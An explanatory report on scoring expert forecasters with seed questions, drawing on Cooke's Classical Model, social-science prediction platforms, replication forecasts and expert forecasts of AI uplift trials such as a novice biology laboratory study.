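# Forecasts of pending AI experiments as calibration questions for AI experts

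## Why expert panels use test questions, and how the answers are scored

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities about quantities that nobody can yet measure. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise it in 1975 and found large differences of opinion among its experts (Colson and Cooke, *Expert Elicitation*, 2018). Analysts have since used it for volcanoes, public health and invasive fish. More recently, they have used it for AI, to estimate, for example, the chance of a catastrophe or how much a chatbot would help an attacker.

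Answers about AI vary widely. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs such panels, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts rather than their knowledge of the subject. Both groups answered the same question, so wording does not explain the more than 150-fold difference.

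Newer estimates are no closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, and an expert estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies. The three estimates cover different events and dates, which explains some of the spread but hardly all of it.

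Anyone who has to act on such numbers must decide which experts' estimates to give more weight. They can't wait to see who was right, because the estimates are meant to help people avoid the catastrophes in question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation with flood insurance, where an actuary can check a model against flood records. The AI catastrophes have not happened, so there are no such records.

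Reputation is a poor substitute for test questions. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which the experts' rankings of one another correlated with years of experience and publication record, but not with how well each person judged. Weighting experts by scientific citations can also produce very inaccurate combined forecasts.

So organisers test how good each expert's judgments are with **seed questions** (also called calibration questions), which have checkable answers that the expert does not know when asked. The organisers convene the panel to answer **target questions**, whose answers usually nobody can check in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes a typical target question: will an AI-related catastrophe kill over a tenth of the world's population within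 five years? The experts' median forecast for 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

**Performance weighting** combines the experts' answers to the target questions, giving more weight to those who did better on the seeds. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) states the assumption behind this method, that people who judge the seeds well will also judge the targets well. Researchers can partly test the assumption by setting weights on some seeds and scoring the combined answers on others, but they can't run this test on the targets themselves.

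### Cooke's Classical Model

The best-known scheme of this sort is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It uses questions about quantities, not yes-or-no events, and experts answer them with **quantile forecasts**. For each question, the expert gives three values that the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Someone predicting what percentage of people will pass a test might say 20, 35 and 60.

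Three values cut the number line into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions the true answers should fall into these intervals in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Once the answers to N seed questions are in, the analyst calculates the share that fell into each interval, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). These shares will almost never equal p exactly, so the analyst needs to know how much of the difference chance could explain. Colson and Cooke give a simplified case in which an expert answers ten questions and should expect one true answer to fall outside her 5%-to-95% range. Larger numbers of misses are harder to attribute to chance, because a perfectly calibrated expert would have three or more about 7% of the time, four or more about 1% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time.

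Cooke's **calibration score** applies the same reasoning to all four intervals at once:

calibration = P( χ²₃ > 2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ) )

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing to it. It equals zero when the observed shares match the expected ones and grows as the difference between them increases. χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals because the four shares must add up to one. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, the quantity on the right of the inequality roughly follows that distribution. The score is therefore a p-value, the probability that an expert with correct probabilities would miss by at least this much by chance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

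This score does not penalize an expert whose middle value is far from the truth, as long as the truth lands in the right intervals often enough. The reason, according to Hanea and Nane, is that seed questions use different units, and there is no natural way to average an error in hours with an error in dollars.

Experts tend to score poorly. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, which involved 322 experts, all recognised specialists. Only 87 scored above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics for rejecting a hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Still, about two-thirds of the studies had at least two experts who scored above 0.05.

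Calibration alone would reward a person who always gives enormous ranges. The second score, **informativeness**, measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a wide default range. For each question the analyst builds that default by taking the span that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, then adding 10% at either end. Let rₖ be the fraction of the default range that the expert's k-th interval takes up. Then

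informativeness = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

averaged over the seed questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane calculate 0.55 for quantiles of 30, 50 and 70, and 1.14 for the tighter 40, 50 and 60. But the score is not simply a measure of width: 15, 17 and 75 earns 1.15, because it packs nearly half the probability between 15 and 17. When the experts' answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude, as they might for the computing power used to train an AI model, Hanea and Nane advise using a logarithmic scale.

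The two scores multiply into a weight:

weight ∝ calibration × informativeness, if calibration is at least α; otherwise zero.

The analyst rescales the weights to add up to one and takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Cooke's school calls this combined distribution the "decision maker". The analyst can score it on the seeds, just as the experts are scored, and chooses the cutoff α that gives it the best score.

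In practice, an expert's weight depends almost entirely on calibration. Colson and Cooke note that informativeness typically differs between the experts in a study by a factor of about three, while calibration differs by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. In 15 of the 33 studies, the version of the method that assigns each expert one fixed weight put all the weight on a single person.

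A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes shows the whole procedure. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about the year 2006, such as the weight of the commercial fish catch and spending on sport fishing. Nobody knew the values at the time; government agencies published them later. The 41 target questions asked for the same quantities in 2025, and for what they would have been if foreign ships had never brought the species in. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Two experts received all the weight, and their combination scored 0.928, compared with 0.044 for a plain average of all nine. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the same 13 questions were used to set the weights and to score the result.

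### Objections to the scoring

Some technical objections matter a good deal for a small panel. A scoring rule is "proper" if an expert gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. Calleo reports in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) that critics have pointed out that the calibration score is not proper. Colson and Cooke answer that the weights, with the cutoff in place, are proper for large sets of questions, but most of the studies they reviewed had only ten questions.

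Ten questions is also very few for distinguishing between experts. The chi-square approximation is rough at that number, and the best possible score is 0.83. Hanea and Nane say that even scores of 0.83 and 0.39 should not count as a real difference between two experts. Yet the weights use the raw scores, so if those two experts were equally informative, the first would get about twice the weight of the second. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds for most panels. That may still be far too few, because Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke's defenders can reply that the scores mainly have to separate tolerable experts from hopeless ones, and that this takes far fewer judgments. Calleo worries about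 the independence assumption, which fails when several questions share a common cause, as questions about a single trial would.

Some argue that organisers don't need to weight experts differently. Hanea and Nane concede that equal weights often work as well for best guesses, but they favour unequal weights for combining the experts' ranges. Williams and colleagues compared three ways of combining the same experts' judgments for one clinical trial. SHELF, a procedure in which experts agree on a shared distribution through discussion, produced a better result than Cooke's weights and the third method. This is limited evidence because the comparison used only one elicitation.

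The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. An expert who gave 70% to something that then happened scores 0.09 on that question, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

### Trend facts and experimental outcomes

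These formulas work with seed questions on any subject, so the organiser of an AI panel can choose between two kinds. A **trend fact** is a question about a published or soon-to-be-published AI quantity, such as a benchmark score, training compute or a number of users. An **experimental-outcome item** asks for the measured result of a specified experiment. It works best with a **pending experiment**, one that is designed or under way but whose result the respondents cannot know.

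One example of a trend fact, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, concerns the "80% time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds four times out of five. A hypothetical example of the other kind is a trial, still running, in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure, half with help from an AI model and half without.

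| | Trend fact | Experimental-outcome item |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What will be the longest 80% time horizon any AI model has reached by the end of 2026? | What percentage of the novices with AI help will complete the procedure? |
| Answer | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, in hours | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, in percent |
| Starting point for the expert | The current record and how fast it has grown | Earlier trials, the difficulty of the procedure, the skill of the novices, the abilities of the model |

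Experts do answer questions of the second kind. In March 2019 Williams and colleagues asked specialists for probability distributions over five proportions in a planned trial of a test for motor neurone disease. One was the share of patients whose disease the new test would detect at once but the existing test would detect only after six months. These proportions were the targets, because the planners needed them to decide how many patients to recruit. The same proportions could have been seeds if another panel had been asked about them while the trial was running.

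A good seed must be checkable, so seeds in both columns need to specify in advance who will publish the number and exactly what they will measure. The expert must also not know the answer, and new results can quickly make a question about a trend easier. When the time-horizon survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone who answered after that date had a much easier question. A benchmark score that is already public is an even worse seed, because the expert can look it up. Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator sit with the experts while they answer seeds about the past, but see no need for one when every seed is a prediction.

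A seed question should require the same judgment as the target question, which is the hardest requirement to meet. General-knowledge questions fail it. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on items like the population of Venice, and that their scores on such items do not predict how they do in their own field. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions from the target's own subject, and suggest ongoing studies and forthcoming official reports as sources. A pending trial and next month's benchmark figure can both fit that description, so the choice between them depends largely on the target. Forecasting METR's time horizon is close to forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability, while forecasting the novices' success rate is close to estimating how much AI would help an amateur do harm.

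Hanea and Nane also want seeds in exactly the same format as the targets, because skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. In AI risk, the main question is often a single probability of catastrophe, and quantile seeds test a different kind of judgment. An organiser can either switch to yes-or-no seeds and Brier scores or break the target into quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the second approach. Its experts give a best guess and a range for how much AI changes each parameter of a risk scenario. Those questions are much closer in form to a seed question about the success rate in one arm of a trial.

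## How well scientists predict social-science studies and replications

Questions about experiments can rank experts only if some people consistently predict results better than others across studies. Most of the evidence on this comes from economics and psychology, where researchers run many experiments and have been collecting forecasts of the results for about a decade.

### One experiment, 208 experts

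In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 314 academics to predict the scores in a single experiment, and 208 gave a full set of forecasts. Online workers had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn, and got a point for each pair of presses. Each group of workers had a different reason to try hard. Some earned money for their points, some earned money for a charity, and some heard how well other workers had done.

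Each academic first saw the average score in three groups: 1,521 points with no payment for points, 2,029 at one cent per hundred points, and 2,175 at ten cents per hundred. They then predicted the averages for 15 other treatments. The workers had already finished, but no outsider knew their scores, so the task was much like forecasting a pending experiment.

The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the real scores across the 15 treatments, and it was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. It missed by about 95 points per treatment, compared with 169 for a typical expert.

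There is an arithmetical reason for this. If fᵢ is one expert's forecast, f̄ is the average forecast and y is the result, then

(f̄ − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the experts' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors that all the experts share, and they made at least one large shared error. They expected a payment of one cent per thousand points to have little effect, and on average they predicted that workers would score about 1,660 points. The workers scored about 1,880.

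So an organiser can do much better than a typical expert by taking a simple average of the panel's answers, without testing anyone. Performance weighting is worth the extra work only if it is more accurate than that average.

DellaVigna and Pope also found that forecasters' academic rank, citations, field and experience with this type of experiment did not correlate with their accuracy, which surprised the forecasters themselves. In Colson and Cooke's review of expert panels, reputation likewise correlated with publications but not with good judgment.

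The economists put the same questions to PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and online workers. The academics beat the non-experts as a group at estimating the number of points, but had no advantage in ranking the treatments. Someone can correctly guess that cash motivates people more than praise and still be wrong by hundreds of points on both. An organiser therefore has to decide which kind of accuracy matters for the target question before concluding whether expertise helps.

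The most encouraging evidence for seed questions comes from DellaVigna and Pope's measure of "revealed ability", which is how well a person did on a question with a known answer. They used the forecast for a payment of four cents per hundred points. Getting it right took little more than reading the instructions, since forecasters already knew the scores at one cent and ten cents and the answer had to be in between. Revealed ability predicted accuracy on the other treatments to some extent, as did measures of effort and confidence. They used these measures together to pick out "superforecasters" among the non-experts. These superforecasters did better than the academics on forecasts that weren't used to select them.

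That is close to what an AI panel would want from its seeds, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears for two reasons. First, the selection worked especially well among non-experts, some of whom had probably not tried very hard and could be screened out by a single easy question. A panel of invited specialists has fewer such people to remove. Second, all the forecasts concerned one experiment, so anyone who worked out how much key-pressing a person can do in ten minutes had an advantage on every question.

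DellaVigna and Pope later tested whether experts could predict how much an experiment's results would change when the experiment itself changed, according to a Chicago Booth article on why experts often predict test results badly. They reran their experiment to compare different groups of people, and in some cases replaced the button-pushing with a coding exercise. The experts expected sizeable differences between demographic groups, but the results were more stable than that. Experts on AI risk constantly have to judge how far a laboratory result applies to the outside world, and those who are good at predicting one experiment's numbers may not be good at this.

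### Simple rules as competitors

An expert whose forecasts look accurate may do no better than a simple rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) covers five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted experimental results, including those of the key-pressing experiment and a set of psychology replications. It compares their predictions with chance, linear models, and simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect" and "all published psychology research is false". The scientists never did better than these alternatives and often did worse. They consistently overestimated how well interventions work and how often published findings hold up.

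This looks hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.77, but the two results measure different things. A correlation ignores the size of the forecasts as long as they rise and fall with the results. An average error doesn't. Suppose an expert predicts three treatment effects, measured in standard deviations of the outcome:

| | Study A | Study B | Study C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | |
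| Expert's forecast | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.160 |
| "No effect" rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Expert's forecast, halved | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.052 |

The expert ranks the studies correctly, which the rule cannot do, but still scores much worse than the rule because the expert's forecasts are too large. Halving the forecasts makes the expert score slightly better than the rule.

To avoid overrating the experts, organisers can enter a simple rule as an extra member of the panel. Cooke's scoring requires quantiles, which could come from the spread of effects in earlier trials of the same sort. If no expert beats the rule, the panel knows little beyond the historical record, at least about the seed questions. Organisers could also enter a language model, since those tested in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) comfortably beat a forecast of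 zero.

### The Social Science Prediction Platform

Learning whether the same people forecast well across studies requires many studies and a record of who predicted what. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which DellaVigna runs with the economist Eva Vivalt, has collected both since 2020. Researchers post a survey about a study before its results are public, and anyone can answer. Recent surveys have covered topics as varied as cash grants to very small businesses in Iraq, a trial of extended unpaid leave at Trip.com, and the price of laptop repairs when customers use different scripts.

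Respondents start with a short description of the study. The page for the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Don Moore, lists the field, the country and a completion time of 15 minutes. According to the abstract, people and language models guessed how others had answered survey questions, then estimated how well they had done. The abstract omits which of the two was more overconfident because that is the subject of the survey. Once a study has results, forecasters can compare their answers with the average forecast and the truth, according to Hoeberling's account of the platform's first ten months.

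Many surveys take only five or ten minutes, but volunteers still stop taking them over time, so the platform pays a standing panel. According to the platform's newsletters, the panel has more than 90 academic researchers. An advertisement that DellaVigna (2025) shared offered members $400 a year, with a $300 bonus for high accuracy. An AI panel will probably have to pay its experts too if they must carefully answer 15 seed questions before reaching the target questions.

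The platform also publishes a ranking, explained on the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Top Forecasters* (2025). It scores each numerical forecast as

error = |forecast − result| / baseline standard deviation,

and averages these errors for each person. The division gets around the problem that seed questions come in different units, because the spread of the outcome among the people in a study provides a common one. Most trend facts have no equivalent, because a record benchmark score is a single number with no group of participants behind it.

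A second ranking compares each forecast with the average forecast on the same question, so that nobody gains by answering only the easy ones. To appear in the first ranking, a person needs at least ten numerical forecasts across at least five studies. Cooke's method also usually uses ten seed questions, but it has no five-study rule. AI panels could copy that rule, because ten questions about a single trial would mostly test whether an expert understood that trial.

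### Accuracy across 100 projects

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the platform's first 100 projects, from 2020 to 2024. People had made 53,298 forecasts about them, and 66 of the projects had results. In *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025), they also invited people to predict how accurate the platform's forecasters would turn out to be.

The forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, though the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Vivalt (2025), in posts about the paper, recommends collecting forecasts but shrinking the predicted effects by about half. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who plans for an effect twice the real size recruits only a quarter of the people required.

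Optimism of this kind would lower experts' scores under Cooke's method even if their ranges were sensibly wide. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the true answer falls below her 5% value once, between her 5% value and her median eight times, and between her median and her 95% value once. Her ranges caught nine answers out of ten, as they should, but her calibration score is only about 0.06 because the truth was usually below her median. If those nine answers had been split four and five around her median, she would have scored 0.68. If the whole panel is optimistic, the weights will go to the least optimistic members. An organiser who suspects a shared bias could also correct everyone's forecasts before combining them, which would preserve the knowledge of experts who ranked the results correctly but misjudged their size.

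Academics forecast more accurately than non-academics. DellaVigna and Vivalt originally called the difference slight but dropped that word when they revised the paper's abstract, although the total numbers of forecasts and projects had not changed. Academics who specialised in a study's field, such as development economists forecasting a development trial, were generally no more accurate than other academics. This counts against choosing forecasters by how closely their speciality matches the study, but the academics' advantage over non-academics suggests that some general familiarity with research helps.

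The paid panel did better than other users. Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people who returned often without being on the panel did not show the same advantage. The panel members had money at stake and had also applied for the job, so the comparison can't separate the effect of paying people from that of recruiting keen ones.

People who said they were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt traces this to particular forecasters who are habitually overconfident. When the analysis compares each person only with themselves, they do slightly better on the questions they feel surer about. An expert's confidence can therefore help us judge which of her own answers to trust, but it is a bad reason to prefer her to a more hesitant colleague. It is also good that calibration dominates Cooke's weights, because informativeness rewards narrow ranges,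 which habitually overconfident forecasters are likely to give.

### Whether a short test would find the good forecasters

DellaVigna and Vivalt report a "substantial" correlation between a person's accuracy on one study and on others, which is the result that matters most for seed questions. They also identify a group of superforecasters. The studies had little in common, and Vivalt says that projects on similar topics have so far reached the platform only by chance. So the skill can't just be knowledge of one subject or experimental set-up, as it might have been in the key-pressing study.

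How useful this is to a panel depends on how strong the correlation is. Let r be the correlation between a person's accuracy on one study and their accuracy on another. A standard formula from psychological testing gives the correlation between a person's average accuracy on k studies and their average on k different ones:

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r = 0.3, the formula gives 0.81 for a test of ten studies, and a second test would rank the experts similarly. With r = 0.1 it gives 0.53, which is still useful. With r = 0.05 it gives 0.34, and the organiser would need about 20 studies to get above 0.5. The formula counts studies, and ten questions about the same study are less informative than ten separate studies whenever an expert's errors on those questions are correlated.

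DellaVigna and Vivalt's revised abstract uses the finding to show how to build "optimal forecasts", which shrink the predicted effects and give more weight to people with a record of accuracy. The platform's summary of the work says that averaging even a small group of forecasts, shrinking them and weighting by past accuracy can "meaningfully improve" the planning of experiments. That assessment covers the three steps together, so an organiser can't tell from it how much weighting adds to averaging and shrinking, which take less work.

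The platform's forecasters also differ from the members of an expert panel. Anyone can join the platform, and part of the correlation could come from a minority who are careless on every survey. Removing them from an average is worthwhile, but it is a different task from telling two conscientious AI researchers apart.

### Replications as yes-or-no questions

A replication repeats a published study with new participants to see whether the finding holds. Researchers usually count it as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. This makes replication outcomes well suited to yes-or-no calibration questions.

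The largest collection of such forecasts comes from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It aimed to find out whether people or software could judge the credibility of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences without the expense of repeating every study. Two teams gathered human forecasts in different ways.

The repliCATS team put people into small groups. Each person read a claim and privately gave a best estimate of the probability that it would replicate, with lowest and highest plausible values. The members then saw one another's estimates and reasons, discussed them, and privately gave a second set of estimates, which the team combined. Replication Markets began with a survey, then let participants trade on each claim. Traders who thought a claim more likely to replicate than its price implied could buy, raising the price, and the organisers took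 the final price as the group's probability. Gordon (2021), in *Estimating credibility of science claims*, analysed forecasts of 3,000 SCORE claims and data from earlier projects, and found that markets predicted replications better than surveys.

In the results SCORE published in 2026, repliCATS and Replication Markets were 76% and 78% accurate. These figures use whichever measure worked best for each method, so they somewhat overstate accuracy. The programme's machine methods did worse.

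How impressive 76% is depends on how often studies replicate. If nine in ten did, a person who always said yes would get 90%. Gordon puts the rate at around half for published findings in these fields, so always giving the same answer or tossing a coin would get about 50%, and the human forecasts were much better than that. On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who is right 77% of the time and always states 77% confidence would get 0.18, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

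Both figures describe groups, but a panel organiser has to score individuals. If one expert could correctly predict 77% of replications and another was only guessing, a test of ten claims with a pass mark of eight would pass the guesser about 5% of the time and the good forecaster only 59% of the time. With 30 claims and a pass mark of 20, the guesser would still pass about 5% of the time, but the good forecaster would pass 94% of the time. Real panels are harder to score, because they have to separate people who are all somewhat better than guessing. Asking for probabilities would help, because they carry more information than right-or-wrong answers, but a panel would still need many yes-or-no seed questions.

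Some of SCORE's forecasts were market prices, which combine many people's views and so can't be used to give one expert more weight than another. The repliCATS procedure produces individual answers, but those given after the discussion partly reflect what other people said. An organiser who wanted to test individuals would have to score the first, private round.

In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, participants used a structured group procedure to judge 100 claims from early papers about the pandemic, and researchers ran new replications of 29 of them. Groups of beginners revised their estimates after discussion significantly more than experienced groups did. In the end, the beginners classified 69% of the checked claims correctly and the experienced participants 61%. That difference of about two claims was not statistically significant,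 but it gives no sign that experience helped. Accuracy was also well below the 76% and 78% from SCORE, which may be because the claims came from hurried work on a new subject. AI research is more like that work than like research in a settled field.

### What carries over to AI experts

These studies can show that forecasting experiments is a measurable skill. But the participants did not forecast AI, and no project had the same people predict trend facts too. We can therefore only infer whether this skill is a better guide to someone's judgment about AI than skill at predicting trend facts.

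The findings about credentials seem the safest to apply to AI experiments. Rank and citations did not identify good forecasters in the key-pressing experiment, nor did field expertise on the platform, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Seniority at an AI laboratory would probably not work much better. An organiser should also expect the plain average of the forecasts to be hard to beat, and should include a simple forecasting rule for comparison.

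Field expertise may fail to improve these forecasts because people who predict experiments well do so by knowing that most interventions achieve little and that small trials give erratic results. If so, a seed about an AI experiment may mostly measure how much someone knows about experiments. An epidemiologist who had barely used a chatbot could outscore an engineer who builds them. That may be the right outcome if the panel is estimating how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory, since the answer depends on people and procedures as well as on the model. But it would give the weight to the wrong person if the panel is forecasting when AI will be able to do a year's work unaided.

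The social-science correction for optimism should not be carried over to AI forecasts. Vivalt's advice to halve predicted effects comes from trials of interventions such as cash transfers and reminders, which work about as well one year as the next. An AI model can improve a great deal between the forecast and the start of a new trial, so forecasters who have learned to expect small effects could underestimate them. AI panels would have to measure the bias from their own seed questions and check it again as the models change.

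Forecasters answer replication questions, like many questions about AI risk, with a single probability that something will happen, but replication questions test a different part of the scale. About half of replications succeed, so forecasters need to tell a claim with a 30% chance of replicating from one with a 70% chance. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides gave probabilities of 0.12% and 20% for an existential catastrophe. Forecasting well near the middle of the scale doesn't show that someone can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, and testing that would take an enormous number of seed questions. Even if each event had a 1% chance, a set of 100 independent questions would contain no events 37% of the time.

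## How well experts predicted trials of people using AI

An **uplift trial** is a randomized trial that measures how much access to AI changes what people can do. These trials seem like a natural source of seed questions for a panel on AI risk, because many disagreements about risk depend on how much an AI model would help someone who couldn't otherwise do the work.

Researchers collected forecasts for two trials of people using AI before the results came in. One trial studied novices in a biology laboratory, and the other studied experienced programmers doing their ordinary work. In both, most forecasters expected AI to help far more than it did. The trials used models from early and mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the results are better evidence about the forecasters than about what people can do with AI now.

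### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR by someone who helped run the laboratory trial. Nobody knew whether using these models would let a beginner do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety classifiers switched off.

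Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate on its own. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

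Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

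Results for the separate tasks were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five, and the biggest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible.

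### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of this table shows the second percentage divided by the first.

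| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The panel's forecast of 12% for the internet-only group was reasonable. If novices had a 12% chance of success, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The forecast of 27% with AI was much worse. At that rate, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes in only about one trial in a million.

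The virologists did worst, although they knew the most about the work. Perhaps people who carry out a procedure every week find it hard to imagine how a beginner would fail at it, though the survey did not test that explanation.

Parry and colleagues warn that the group differences are noisy, and none of their tests reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The closest compared the virologists with everyone else on the AI group's success rate (p = 0.065). Comparing superforecasters with all the domain experts gave p-values of 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet-only group. They consider the order of the three groups robust because it held in more than 75% of samples when they repeatedly resampled the respondents. But a result that might fail in nearly a quarter of samples is a weak basis for preferring superforecasters on the next panel.

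The ranking also depends on whether an organiser needs a panel to estimate how likely an amateur is to succeed or how much AI adds to the danger. The success rates are the better test for the first task, and the ratio between them is better for the second. The virologists badly overestimated both success rates, but their medians imply that AI would raise success by a factor of 1.3. This matches the pooled model's estimate for the three core tasks, which has a wide range around it. The superforecasters' medians imply a factor of two. Dividing one of a group's medians by the other is a crude way to work out what its members believed, and the virologists may just have been lucky.

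### Did the accurate forecasters see less risk?

The same survey included a question about the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" includes both laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The survey is the closest case yet to a panel that uses experimental outcomes as seeds for a question about catastrophic risk.

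Parry and colleagues ranked the respondents on 12 questions with known answers, using the S-score, which rewards accurate and informative quantile forecasts. The top fifth was 15 people: ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77 respondents.

That gap is small next to the disagreement within the panel. A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Among the 15 respondents who were most accurate on the seed questions, the equivalent figures were 0.01% and 0.725%, still a difference of about 70-fold.

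The gap could also be chance. By a rough calculation, the median of a random 15 of the 77 would fall between the panel's 29th and 71st percentiles 95% of the time. That range covers nearly the whole distance from 0.005% to 1%.

Even if the gap is real, better judgment may not explain it. Superforecasters made up 39% of the panel but 67% of the top fifth. They may give lower estimates of catastrophic risk for other reasons, since most of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk were superforecasters too. An organiser could check this by comparing accurate superforecasters with inaccurate ones, but with only 30 superforecasters the comparison would be very noisy.

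People who habitually give low numbers, or high ones, can also look accurate on a single trial by luck. Few novices succeeded in this trial, so a person who gives low numbers to everything would have looked accurate and would also have given a low outbreak risk. To distinguish skill from habit, an organiser would need forecasts from the same people on several trials, some with large effects and some with small ones.

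Accurate forecasters might also give low estimates because they understand why novices fail in a laboratory, which is a reason to think AI-assisted attacks are less likely. Seed questions should pick up this kind of knowledge. But we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from it, and nobody can check the outbreak forecasts until 2028 is over. Even then, one year's outcome would barely help us tell whether 0.18% or 0.3% was the better forecast.

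### What the forecasters did with the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, six lowered their estimates, eight kept them and one raised them, and the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

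So telling everybody the result moved the panel's median about as far as picking out the best forecasters had. An advantage of using experimental outcomes as seeds is that, if the experiment bears on the target, the answers give the whole panel new evidence even if they fail to show whom to trust. An organiser who wants both benefits should collect the target forecasts twice, before and after revealing the answers.

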